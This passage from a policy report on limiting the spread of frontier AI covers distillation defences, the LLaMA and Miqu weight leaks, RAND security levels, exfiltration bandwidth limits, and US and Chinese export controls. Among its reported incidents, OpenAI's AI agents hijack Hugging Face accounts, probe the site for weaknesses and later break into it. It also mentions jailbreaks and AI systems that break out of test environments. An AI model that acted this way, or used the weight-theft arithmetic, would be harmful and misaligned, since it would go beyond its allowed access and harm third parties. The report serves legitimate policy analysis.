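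This evidence is thin because each claim about the safeguards rests on one anonymous source, and neither company answered Reuters's questions. A late developer may also prefer to blame foreign obstruction. The report attributes most of the longer delays, including a possible slip of GLM-5.5 into 2027, to lost access to computing power. The delay attributable to safeguards is much smaller. Before the new chip rules, Z.ai still hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, which suggests a delay of weeks, and the source blamed the safeguards for only part of it.

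Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation are likely to affect some developers sooner than limits on computing power, because they disrupt the post-training behind interim releases. He expects computing limits to do more harm to the large pre-training runs that flagship models need. His reasoning fits how distillation works, but events in November seemed not to follow that pattern. Z.ai released an interim model, GLM-5.4, three days before the Reuters report, while the flagship was running late. Nobody has said publicly whether GLM-5.4 was also late.

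Still, the report weakens Just Security's claim that technical defences cannot change what these companies do. Moonshot is unlikely to have switched teacher models if the old ones were still easy to use. Brockman's view that distillation is "ultimately" a technical question also seems more plausible than it did in July, at least for the models that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves guard.

### The least guarded provider

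Moonshot's move to Google and Meta shows the main weakness of defending one API at a time. A follower needs only one good model to distil from, so if one company shuts it out completely, it loses at most the difference between that company's model and the best one it can still query. Among leading American developers, that difference is often small. A perfect defence of Claude Mythos Preview alone would have denied followers comparable answers for only the few weeks before GPT-5.5 went on sale.

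Z.ai made the same kind of switch on a smaller scale. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, which has stronger cyber safeguards than Anthropic's other public models. The safeguards spoiled the results, so the researchers switched to Opus 4.6 and the other American company's leading model, which they chose expressly because they judged them to be less well guarded. Fable's safeguards worked, but their main effect was to change which model Z.ai copied. One of the replacements was an older Anthropic model, so a developer that wants to protect an ability has to guard every model it sells that has it.

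Keeping a model off the market prevents direct copying. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not available to the general public. But a company that sells to almost nobody gives up most of the income that pays for its next model, and it gains little unless its rivals also withhold their models.

Providers could reduce the problem by agreeing on similar safeguards and warning each other about suspicious accounts. OpenAI has passed its findings to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and to government channels. CNAS reports that legal and privacy rules still restrict how developers share live signals with each other. Google and Meta would have to take part, and Reuters's account suggests that in November their models were still easier to copy.

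An agreement among American companies would not cover open-weight models, which are the easiest teachers to use. Anyone who can run a downloaded model can read all of its output probabilities and train on them, without an account that a provider could close. Once one Chinese developer has copied an ability from an American model and released the resulting model, the others can learn the ability from that copy.

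## Can model weights be kept from leaking or being stolen?

Distillation produces an imperfect copy, but someone who obtains the weights gets the model itself and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The weights of two well-known models have leaked, in both cases after the developer had given copies to outsiders.

### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta offered the weights to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who asked for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, where people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server for a company to shut down. Futurism's *Loose Lips* reported that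 Meta did not deny the leak and that the source was most likely someone with early access.

Meta responded with takedown requests. Vice reported that a copy on GitHub, a site for sharing code, went offline after Meta complained of copyright infringement. The head of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, also cautioned users against uploading the weights. These efforts did little to stop the spread. CyberScoop found that anyone could easily download the model from various torrents, and that someone had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page.

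The second leak came from a customer of Mistral, a French AI company. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The copy was quantised, meaning it stored each weight less precisely to save space. In early tests, users found that it matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most respects, according to The Decoder.

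Mensch left a comment on the page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but he did not demand a takedown. The files were still up when VentureBeat reported the story. Mistral had put a watermark in the weights, a hidden pattern that can show where a copy came from. This may help a company find out who leaked a model, but it doesn't stop people from using the leaked copy.

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites these two cases when it says that one, "and arguably two", of the most capable models of their time have leaked irreversibly. The cases are good evidence that a developer cannot recall weights once the public has them, although only Meta tried. We can learn little from them about how well a company can guard weights that never leave its own data centres. The models were also small. The largest LLaMA has 65 billion parameters, so at two bytes per parameter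 it takes up 130 gigabytes (GB), which fits on a laptop.

### No confirmed theft of frontier weights

No developer of a closed frontier model has publicly confirmed that anyone stole its weights. Headlines described several incidents in 2026 as leaks or thefts, but those incidents exposed something other than weights.

Anthropic had three security lapses in two months, two of them in March. In one, a configuration error exposed nearly 3,000 unpublished files from its website, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, according to Techzine's *Details leak on Anthropic's "step-change" Mythos model*. In the other, the company accidentally published about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Copies spread despite takedown requests, as Halligan recounts in *AI wobbles, leaks*, but the code was for the program that connects users to the model and did not include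 the weights.

In April, a group of unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, reportedly by guessing its online location, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. They were able to use the model, but its weights did not leak. *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that the group got in through an outside contractor's access on the day Anthropic began its limited release. Securing the weights is therefore not enough to prevent unauthorised use of a model, although a developer can end this kind of access once it notices.

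Criminals also steal access to models on a large scale. Google researchers found sellers offering Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models at discounts of up to 97%, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes attackers using models that their owners left open to the internet. The security company Symantec set up one such model as a decoy and received instructions for an automated hacking campaign. The attackers had included a jailbreak, a prompt meant to stop the model from refusing, but if they had possessed the weights, they could have trained the refusals away.

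Around the start of November 2026, an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, offered what they described as a stolen copy of Anthropic's next Mythos-class model, saved about 93% of the way through pre-training. The posting, titled *numbat*, listed the first of 772 files, which were supposed to total 7.72 terabytes, and the user said the rest were uploading. As evidence, burner22 pointed out that the files were consistent with one another and that the name "numbat" appeared in the leaked Claude Code source. But a hoaxer could have taken the name from that source and filled well-formed files with random numbers. It would be more convincing if someone loaded the complete set and found that it predicted text better than any public model. The claim has not been publicly confirmed.

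### Why a lack of known thefts proves little

A thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

A laboratory can also miss what its own systems are sending out. In May 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe the site for weaknesses, two months before they broke into it. OpenAI disclosed part of this activity in August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher in Germany later found the rest. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had made them public. No weights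 were involved, but a company that misses its own agents' traffic might also miss a thief who copies its weights out slowly.

The absence of known cases is much better evidence about public leaks than about secret thefts. If anyone had posted a complete, working copy of a leading closed model, people would be using it, and journalists, researchers and the developer could see it too. So public leaks of closely guarded weights have probably been very rare, but nobody outside the intelligence services can say whether secret thefts have been.

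### Which attackers can a laboratory stop?

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker than the last. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from guessing passwords to bribing employees and staging an armed break-in.

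The experts judged how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. The researchers used these scores to decide which defences each level should include. For example, if only states can carry out an attack, a company does not need to defend against it until SL4 or SL5.

| Level | Attack it should withstand | What the attacker would probably do with the weights |
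|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur's attempt | Post them online |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Sell them or demand a ransom |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorists and disgruntled employees | Sell, publish or use them |
| SL4 | A capable state's standard operations | Keep them secret |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | Keep them secret |

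The last column is an inference from what each attacker would gain and is not part of RAND's scheme. It matters for nonproliferation because SL3 should prevent most of the thefts that would lead to publication of the weights.

Laboratories do not publish their own security ratings on this scale. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) estimated that most were between completing SL2 and reaching SL3, with some well below that and a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from 2026, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. These are outsiders' estimates, and Thiergart co-leads a group that promotes SL5, but both sources agree that the companies cannot reliably keep out a determined state.

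The companies' own claims are consistent with that. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all claimed that their security keeps extremists from stealing the weights of their most powerful models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that 11 published company policies cover the security of weights. But *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compared the companies' plans and found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states, and that it did not seem to be on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than SL4, which it reserved for AI that could fully automate AI research.

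Employees are a threat at every level. RAND's experts disagreed about what states can do, but they generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Both known leaks came, or probably came, from someone authorized to hold a copy. A frontier laboratory can reduce this risk by letting staff run a model but not read or download its weights, since most of their work does not require a full copy.

### What SL5 would cost

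Developers want to sell access to their models, which requires connecting them to the internet. But Thiergart says SL5 could involve air-gapping, or physically separating the computers from outside networks, and she leaves open whether a company could still serve customers at that level. Strict limits on who may know what would also slow research, and the American security clearance process is too slow for an industry that depends heavily on foreign staff.

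Her group set out in 2025 to make SL5 possible for American laboratories within three years. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Companies still have to redesign data centres around the standard, and Thiergart expects that to take cooperation between laboratories, cloud companies and the government. Until they do, policies cannot rely on keeping weights from the strongest intelligence services.

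### Size as a defence

Weights are much larger than most secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some research ideas can leak in a brief conversation. The weights of the largest open models, by contrast, take up about 1 TB, according to Barnett. Because weights are so large, a developer can help protect them by limiting how much data may leave the computers that hold them.

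If the weights take up *S* gigabytes and a thief can send out *r* gigabytes a day, the transfer takes

*t* = *S* / *r*

days. An ordinary fast connection of one gigabit per second can carry 10,800 GB a day, so a thief could send 1 TB (1,000 GB) in a little over two hours. If the developer allows only 10 GB a day to leave, the same transfer takes 100 days, even if the thief uses the whole allowance. If the thief has to stay below a tenth of the allowance to avoid notice, it takes 1,000 days.

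Such a limit is useful even if it only delays a theft. AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. If the transfer takes longer than seven months, the thief would probably get comparable hacking ability sooner by waiting for an open-weight model. For a 1 TB model, that means keeping the thief below about 5 GB a day. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) show in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compressing the weights can shorten the transfer considerably, so a developer needs a stricter limit than this.

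The limit is hardest to apply where a model has many customers. Text takes about four bytes per token, so a service that generated a trillion tokens a day would send out 4 TB of legitimate answers. A single limit high enough to allow that would be far too loose to protect the weights. The developer would have to set a separate, much lower limit for each group of servers and make sure a thief could not send parts of the weights out through several groups. Selling the model through several cloud companies makes this harder, because each of them has to enforce the limits too.

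Limits on network traffic also don't stop someone from carrying a copy out of the building. A portable drive can hold 1 TB, and Thiergart said in 2025 that some researchers still had weights on their own laptops. Keeping the weights only in guarded data centres would close off that route and make the network limits more useful.

### Why nobody can verify deletion

Barnett argues that nobody can currently check whether a company has obeyed a government order to destroy a model, or whether a thief who returned a stolen model has kept copies despite promising not to. Deleting a file is easy, but proving to someone else that no other copy exists is an unsolved problem.

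Ordinary training makes weights harder to protect, because developers train a frontier model on many chips at once, with copies of the weights spread across them, and save the model's state at many points along the way. Even if tamper-proof records accounted for every saved copy, someone might still extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips. Barnett adds that this would be much easier for a developer who wanted to keep a secret copy than for an outsider, because the developer controls the hardware.

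Nuclear material is easier for inspectors to account for than model weights because it cannot be copied. When a country gives up its weapons, inspectors can compare its remaining enriched uranium or plutonium with the amount its plants could have produced. They may miss some, but the total is limited. Model weights can be copied like any other file, so a search that finds no copies is little evidence that none exist.

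Barnett concludes that a government worried about catastrophic misuse should prevent such a model from being trained. If a developer trains one anyway, he thinks the government should monitor the developer's computers and any attempt to take the weights elsewhere. This goes much further than most nonproliferation proposals. His argument about deletion also holds for less dangerous models, but the risk from one hidden copy of those may be low enough to accept. Switching a model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 after the Commerce Department's directive, denies it to customers even though the weights survive.

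### Secret theft and public leaks

A state that steals weights has reasons to keep them to itself. Publishing them would reveal the theft, help its rivals and probably prompt the victim to fix the security flaw. The state could use the model for espionage or research, or train its own models on the complete output probabilities that an API hides. If it kept the weights secret, criminals and individuals would gain nothing directly. Barnett thinks that when only a limited group has the weights, authorities might still be able to stop further spread, although they could hardly verify that they had succeeded.

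A public leak spreads a model much further than a secret theft does, but it also warns defenders. Software companies can test their products against the leaked model and fix the flaws it finds. After a secret theft, they may still believe that only trusted organisations have the capability, and so delay fixing flaws in their products.

How much a state gains from one theft depends on how far behind it is. If its own companies trail the frontier by six months, a stolen model saves it about six months, unless the model also speeds up its research. After that, the state has to steal again or rely on its own developers' models, which may be published anyway. The gain from theft grows if other controls work. If chip controls and safeguards against distillation lengthened the lag to two years, a single theft could save the state four times as much time, and the laboratories would need SL5 more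 than they do now.

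## Can one country restrict AI while a rival publishes model weights?

Good security protects weights that a developer wants to keep private, but it doesn't help when a developer in another country publishes its weights. A government that restricts its own companies therefore has to consider the weights that foreign companies publish, which in 2026 came mostly from Chinese ones.

### The most permissive publisher sets the public level

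Let *cⱼ* be the capability of the best model that developer *j* has published, with zero for a developer that has published nothing. The best capability that anyone can download is then

*P* = max(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *cₙ*)

A government can hold *P* down only by restraining the developer that would otherwise publish the most capable model, and only to the level of the next-best publisher. Suppose an American company wants to publish a model at level 60 when the best Chinese open-weight model is at 50. An American ban keeps ten points of capability from the public until a Chinese company publishes at 60, after which the ban no longer lowers *P*. *P* also never falls, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

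An American ban on publishing frontier weights would therefore have had little effect in 2026. The leading American laboratories already kept their best models private, and the strongest open-weight models came from China. Restricting who could use the closed American models withheld only their advantage over the Chinese models. In July that advantage was small in some kinds of coding and larger in hacking.

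The formula simplifies by treating capability as a single number. A publisher can be ahead in one skill and behind in another, or remove a dangerous skill before release. The formula also covers only published models. A rival state's laboratories cannot download an unpublished American model, so a restriction may still hold back that state even when it no longer keeps anything from criminals.

### Kimi K3 and the American response

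Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights, a 1.56-terabyte download, later that month (Graham and Xu, *Kimi's Tightrope*). By then the model had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for frontend coding, and the White House had accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Fable.

Singh reports in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies that illegally copied American technology could face sanctions or be put on the Entity List. Companies on that list need a US government licence to buy advanced American technology, including Nvidia's best chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began investigating whether Chinese companies had obtained restricted chips through unofficial channels. The government was also debating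 ways to block or discourage the use of Chinese open-weight models in the United States.

None of these measures could remove a copy of Kimi K3 from anyone's computer.

| Option | Who would have to obey | Who could still run Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial sanctions on Moonshot | Banks, investors and companies that deal with it | Anyone with a copy and the hardware |
| Entity List or tighter chip limits | Suppliers of American technology | Anyone with a copy and the hardware |
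| Ban on use in the United States | American companies and individuals | Everyone abroad, and Americans who ignore the ban |

The first two options would make it harder for Moonshot to build its next model, while the third would mostly affect law-abiding Americans. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews commentary, objects that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage without reducing the hacking threat, since everyone else in the world could still get the models. Semafor's technology editor similarly wrote in *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* that you "can't stop software at the border".

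Moonshot's licence gives the US government a little extra power to restrict Kimi K3. Any company with revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can sell access to the model as a cloud service. Graham and Xu point out that almost every cloud platform that resells models is above that limit. The US government could forbid such agreements, and the large American platforms would then have to drop the model. This would inconvenience casual users, many of whom depend on these platforms because Kimi K3 is too big for a home computer. But companies could still run the model internally without paying, platforms in other countries could keep selling access, and criminal groups would ignore the licence.

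American industry mostly opposed restrictions. In the 24 July letter that Microsoft published, more than 200 companies and organisations accepted that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas. Many signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon, sell chips or cloud services for running open-weight models, so they stand to lose from restrictions.

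Some evidence supports their point about defence. According to the commentary on ChinaTechNews, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to respond to the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July. But attackers use such models too. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

### What Washington had done by December

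The United States does not appear to have imposed the threatened sanctions on Moonshot or a general ban on using Chinese models. But on 23 November, the Commerce Department moved to put seven companies in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia on the Entity List. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the department cited the risk of chip diversion. One of the seven was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba told Bloomberg that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*.

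These listings affect the supply of hardware for future models, but not the weights that Chinese companies have already published. They also don't automatically cover a listed company's affiliates. A rule that would extend them to affiliates is on hold until 10 January 2027, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), so if the department listed Moonshot before then, Moonshot's affiliates would not automatically be covered.

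The government was also reluctant to use the list before Kimi K3 appeared. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen agency 深圳市商务发展促进中心, reported in June that the department had held off listing more than a hundred Chinese companies.

### Restricting American models instead

Washington acted faster against an American company. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on vetting new models. The order set up a voluntary process for the government to examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. The directive was compulsory and took effect at once. It covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the government's letter gave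 no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department lifted the controls within three weeks without explaining them.

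The directive made no exception for allies. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy among the countries that lost access. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". Al Carns, a British MP who had just resigned as armed forces minister, complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been studying or testing the model (Antena 3, *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*, citing Euronews). The practical harm was probably small, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 only that week and left its other models running.

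The security benefit was probably small too. Foreigners could still use other American models or download GLM-5.2, so the directive denied them only the capabilities that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had and those models lacked, and only for a few weeks.

The political effect may last longer. A European Commission spokesperson said such measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called for stronger technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The article also quotes two German researchers, Konrad Rieck and Gitta Kutyniok, who want Europe to build its own capable models. If Europe did so, more developers could publish weights, and American restrictions would be less effective.

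Europe is unlikely to match models like Mythos soon. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute said in a statement published by the Science Media Center that Europe cannot compete with such models and should secure its access through contracts and trade policy. Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen, said that the French company Mistral has "fallen far behind" and that Europe lacks the data centres and power stations it would need.

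### China's Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed their own export controls on the models that had been worrying American officials. Their proposal, Announcement 48, would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of the 23 that concern AI, six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a commentary by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

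The restricted technologies include the core of any large model that passes one of three thresholds. A company would need a licence to export its weights, source code, architecture design or methods for improving training if the model

- took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train,
- has at least 2 trillion parameters, or
- has reached a "global leading" level, which means a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

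ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found that the two thresholds differ greatly in which models they cover. No released Chinese model was estimated to have passed the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Chinese training compute grew 4.1 times a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, the largest runs would reach the first threshold in about 14 months. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second threshold, but developers could stay below it by making their models slightly smaller.

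The "global leading" test is the broadest, because the rankings can measure usage, safety or training efficiency as well as performance, and the draft doesn't name a ranking body. But because the test depends on rank, a model can stop meeting it as better ones appear. A model with 1.5 trillion parameters that ranks fifteenth in the world would meet none of the three thresholds, even if it could do everything the previous year's leader could. The licensing rules would therefore do more to delay the publication of the newest Chinese models than to keep any particular capability from the public.

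The proposed prohibitions come closer to denial. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, they cover AI systems with a high success rate at writing and running malicious code, evading security defences, breaking out of test environments and copying themselves. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) adds that the ban on malicious-code technology applies to systems able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. If Beijing adopts and enforces these rules, a Chinese company could not publish a new model that meets the description.

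Beijing's draft AI export controls would not cover access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts anything already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. The published weights of Kimi K3 would therefore be exempt, and ChinaTalk notes that companies have a reason to release their next large models before the rule becomes final.

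### Does publishing weights count as an export?

Part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the Commerce Ministry before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The ministry can also require registration in other cases.

Posting weights on a public website doesn't clearly fit this list, because the developer doesn't choose a foreign buyer or sign a contract with one. But open-weight models usually come with a licence that foreigners can accept, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal cite licensing model weights as an example of what companies must register. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing, according to ChinaTalk.

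The ministry's plans for the final rules also suggest that it considers publishing an export. It has promised automatic licences for open-sourcing restricted technology, and a company would not need a licence if publishing were not an export. But Akin's lawyers wrote on 20 November that it was still unsettled which activities companies must register.

An early test came four days after the announcement, when DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that helps AI models run more efficiently. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that DeepInfer could count as restricted technology because the draft covers methods for speeding up inference and DeepInfer supports one of the world's most-used models. The draft is too vague to settle the question.

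The rules' effect on open-weight models depends mainly on how automatic the licences are. The ministry says companies will be able to export as soon as they report. Colville writes that China has no established procedure for automatic licences in technology exports, and that the equivalent licence for imported goods usually takes ten working days. He expects the ministries to monitor open-source releases more than obstruct them, but notes that they would gain the power to delay or block a release later.

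### After the comment period

The comment period ended on 15 November. Two days later, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, described the proposed treatment of open-source AI as "immediate approval upon filing". The government does not seem to have issued a final catalogue by early December, since *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), an article by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer dated 3 December, still treats the changes as a proposal.

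Some Chinese companies changed their releases without waiting for the proposed export ban. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched the latest model in its flagship Qwen series without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

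This is the best evidence so far that a government can influence what Chinese developers publish, though it shows this only for China's own government. It does not prove that the draft caused each decision. Alibaba runs China's leading cloud business, so it also gains when customers have to use the model on its servers. Removing a skill is also not a complete solution. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving hacking material out of the training data is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but that no method can eliminate the risk. People who download the weights can also try to train the missing skill back in.

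### Why Chinese companies publish

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and so few people used it that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. Graham and Xu write that practically nobody in the United States had heard of Moonshot until users found its models to be a cheap and effective way to write code.

Publishing a model's weights also makes up for a shortage of computing power, because people who download the model run it on hardware the developer doesn't have to provide. Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups after Kimi K3 came out because it could not serve everyone. Publishing also reaches customers who will not send confidential data to any outside company, least of all a Chinese one, but will run a Chinese model on their own machines.

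The strategy has won users. Singh cites a Nikkei Asia report that, every week since February, Chinese models have made up at least 30% of business use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between hundreds of models. Developers there are probably more willing than most to try a cheaper model, so the share across all businesses may be lower. Colville describes open-sourcing as a key part of the Chinese leadership's AI strategy, which includes supplying cheap AI to poorer countries.

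These motives could weaken. Moonshot added the licence condition to Kimi K3 because other companies earn money by selling access to models that it paid to train. It also planned a final funding round, at a reported valuation of about $50 billion, before listing its shares in Hong Kong, and shareholders will want more of the income from its models. A company that is trying to catch up can use free weights to win attention, but one with the best model could charge for access and would have more to lose from being copied. If Moonshot had enough chips to serve all its customers, it would also need other people's hardware less.

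Developers may also become more worried about misuse. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm". Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen, quoted in The Decoder, warns Europeans not to count on commercial companies to keep releasing open-weight models.

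### The case for mutual restraint

The United States and China each achieve little by restricting their own publishers if the other country's publishers continue to release models, but both would benefit if both withheld the same dangerous capabilities. A criminal group can use a Chinese model against a Chinese power station as easily as against an American one. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that China's Commerce Ministry justified its draft controls by saying non-state actors could use such technology to attack critical infrastructure and government systems. American supporters of nonproliferation make a similar argument.

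This kind of restraint could begin without a verified agreement because anyone can see which weights a company has published, though governments would struggle to detect secret training. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities before Moonshot released the weights, and Chinese agencies could test an American open-weight model the same way.

However, the two governments have somewhat different aims. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property. It also notes that China has used its export catalogue to gain leverage from industries it dominates. A government with that aim could license a model when publication suits it, whatever the risk to others. Both governments would also be tempted to let their companies keep publishing model weights, since publishing wins a country users around the world.

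### Whether other publishers would fill the gap

If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, *P* would stay the same until someone else published a better one. How long that took would depend on how far behind the next publisher was.

The lag formula from the section on open-weight models gives a rough estimate of the delay. If compute grows 4.1 times a year and *g* is 6, a publisher with half the leading Chinese developers' compute would reach any given capability level about two and a half months after them, and one with a tenth of their compute would take about nine months. Most measurements put the current lag between closed and open-weight models at three to eight months. Adding that to the nine months gives a total of about 12 to 17 months, within the year or two that many supporters of nonproliferation hope for.

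The estimate assumes that every capable Chinese developer stops at once. If Beijing restrained only Moonshot and Alibaba, then DeepSeek, Z.ai or Xiaomi could replace them within months. It also assumes that the next publisher has much less compute, which would be true of Mistral but not of the largest American companies. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) notes that Nvidia is already working with AI developers to expand access to open models. If that effort produced the world's best open-weight model, an American ban on publishing it would finally have an effect, and Chinese restraint would add little without one.

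## Do chip controls still limit who can train frontier models?

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips. The United States has restricted China's purchases of these chips since 2022 and its rental of them since November 2026. Chinese developers still train with far less compute than the American leaders, but according to Epoch AI, their best models have trailed the American ones by only seven months on average since 2023.

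### Why so few companies can make an AI chip

Chip design is the easiest stage to enter. Nvidia dominates it, but Google designs its own chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Google's partner Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026. The H100, a chip from 2022, is the usual unit for comparing AI hardware. A new designer's main difficulty is software, because developers have spent almost two decades writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system.

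A factory then makes the chip by printing billions of transistors onto silicon in hundreds of steps. Small errors at each step can ruin most of the output. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips because it has spent decades learning to keep those errors rare. Samsung and Intel are its only close competitors, and a new factory costs tens of billions of dollars.

Chip factories print the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML sells. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell these machines to China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, therefore has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips.

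An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Without it, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all the world's supply. HBM is hard to make because one bad layer can spoil a whole stack.

Most of this work happens outside the United States, but the US government claims authority over foreign chips made with American technology. TSMC may therefore need an American licence to send a chip from Taiwan to China. The chip stays under American rules after a foreign company builds it into a server (National Law Review, 2026).

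### From the first controls to the H200 exception

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, restricted China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them. Nvidia could still sell chips with slower connections to other chips, so it designed the H800, which DeepSeek later used to train V3. In October 2023, BIS replaced the connection-speed test with one based on computing power relative to the chip's area. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS also restricted more chipmaking equipment and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through them.

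Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence even for chips they install abroad. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes that package as meant to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

The Biden administration went further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of some models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

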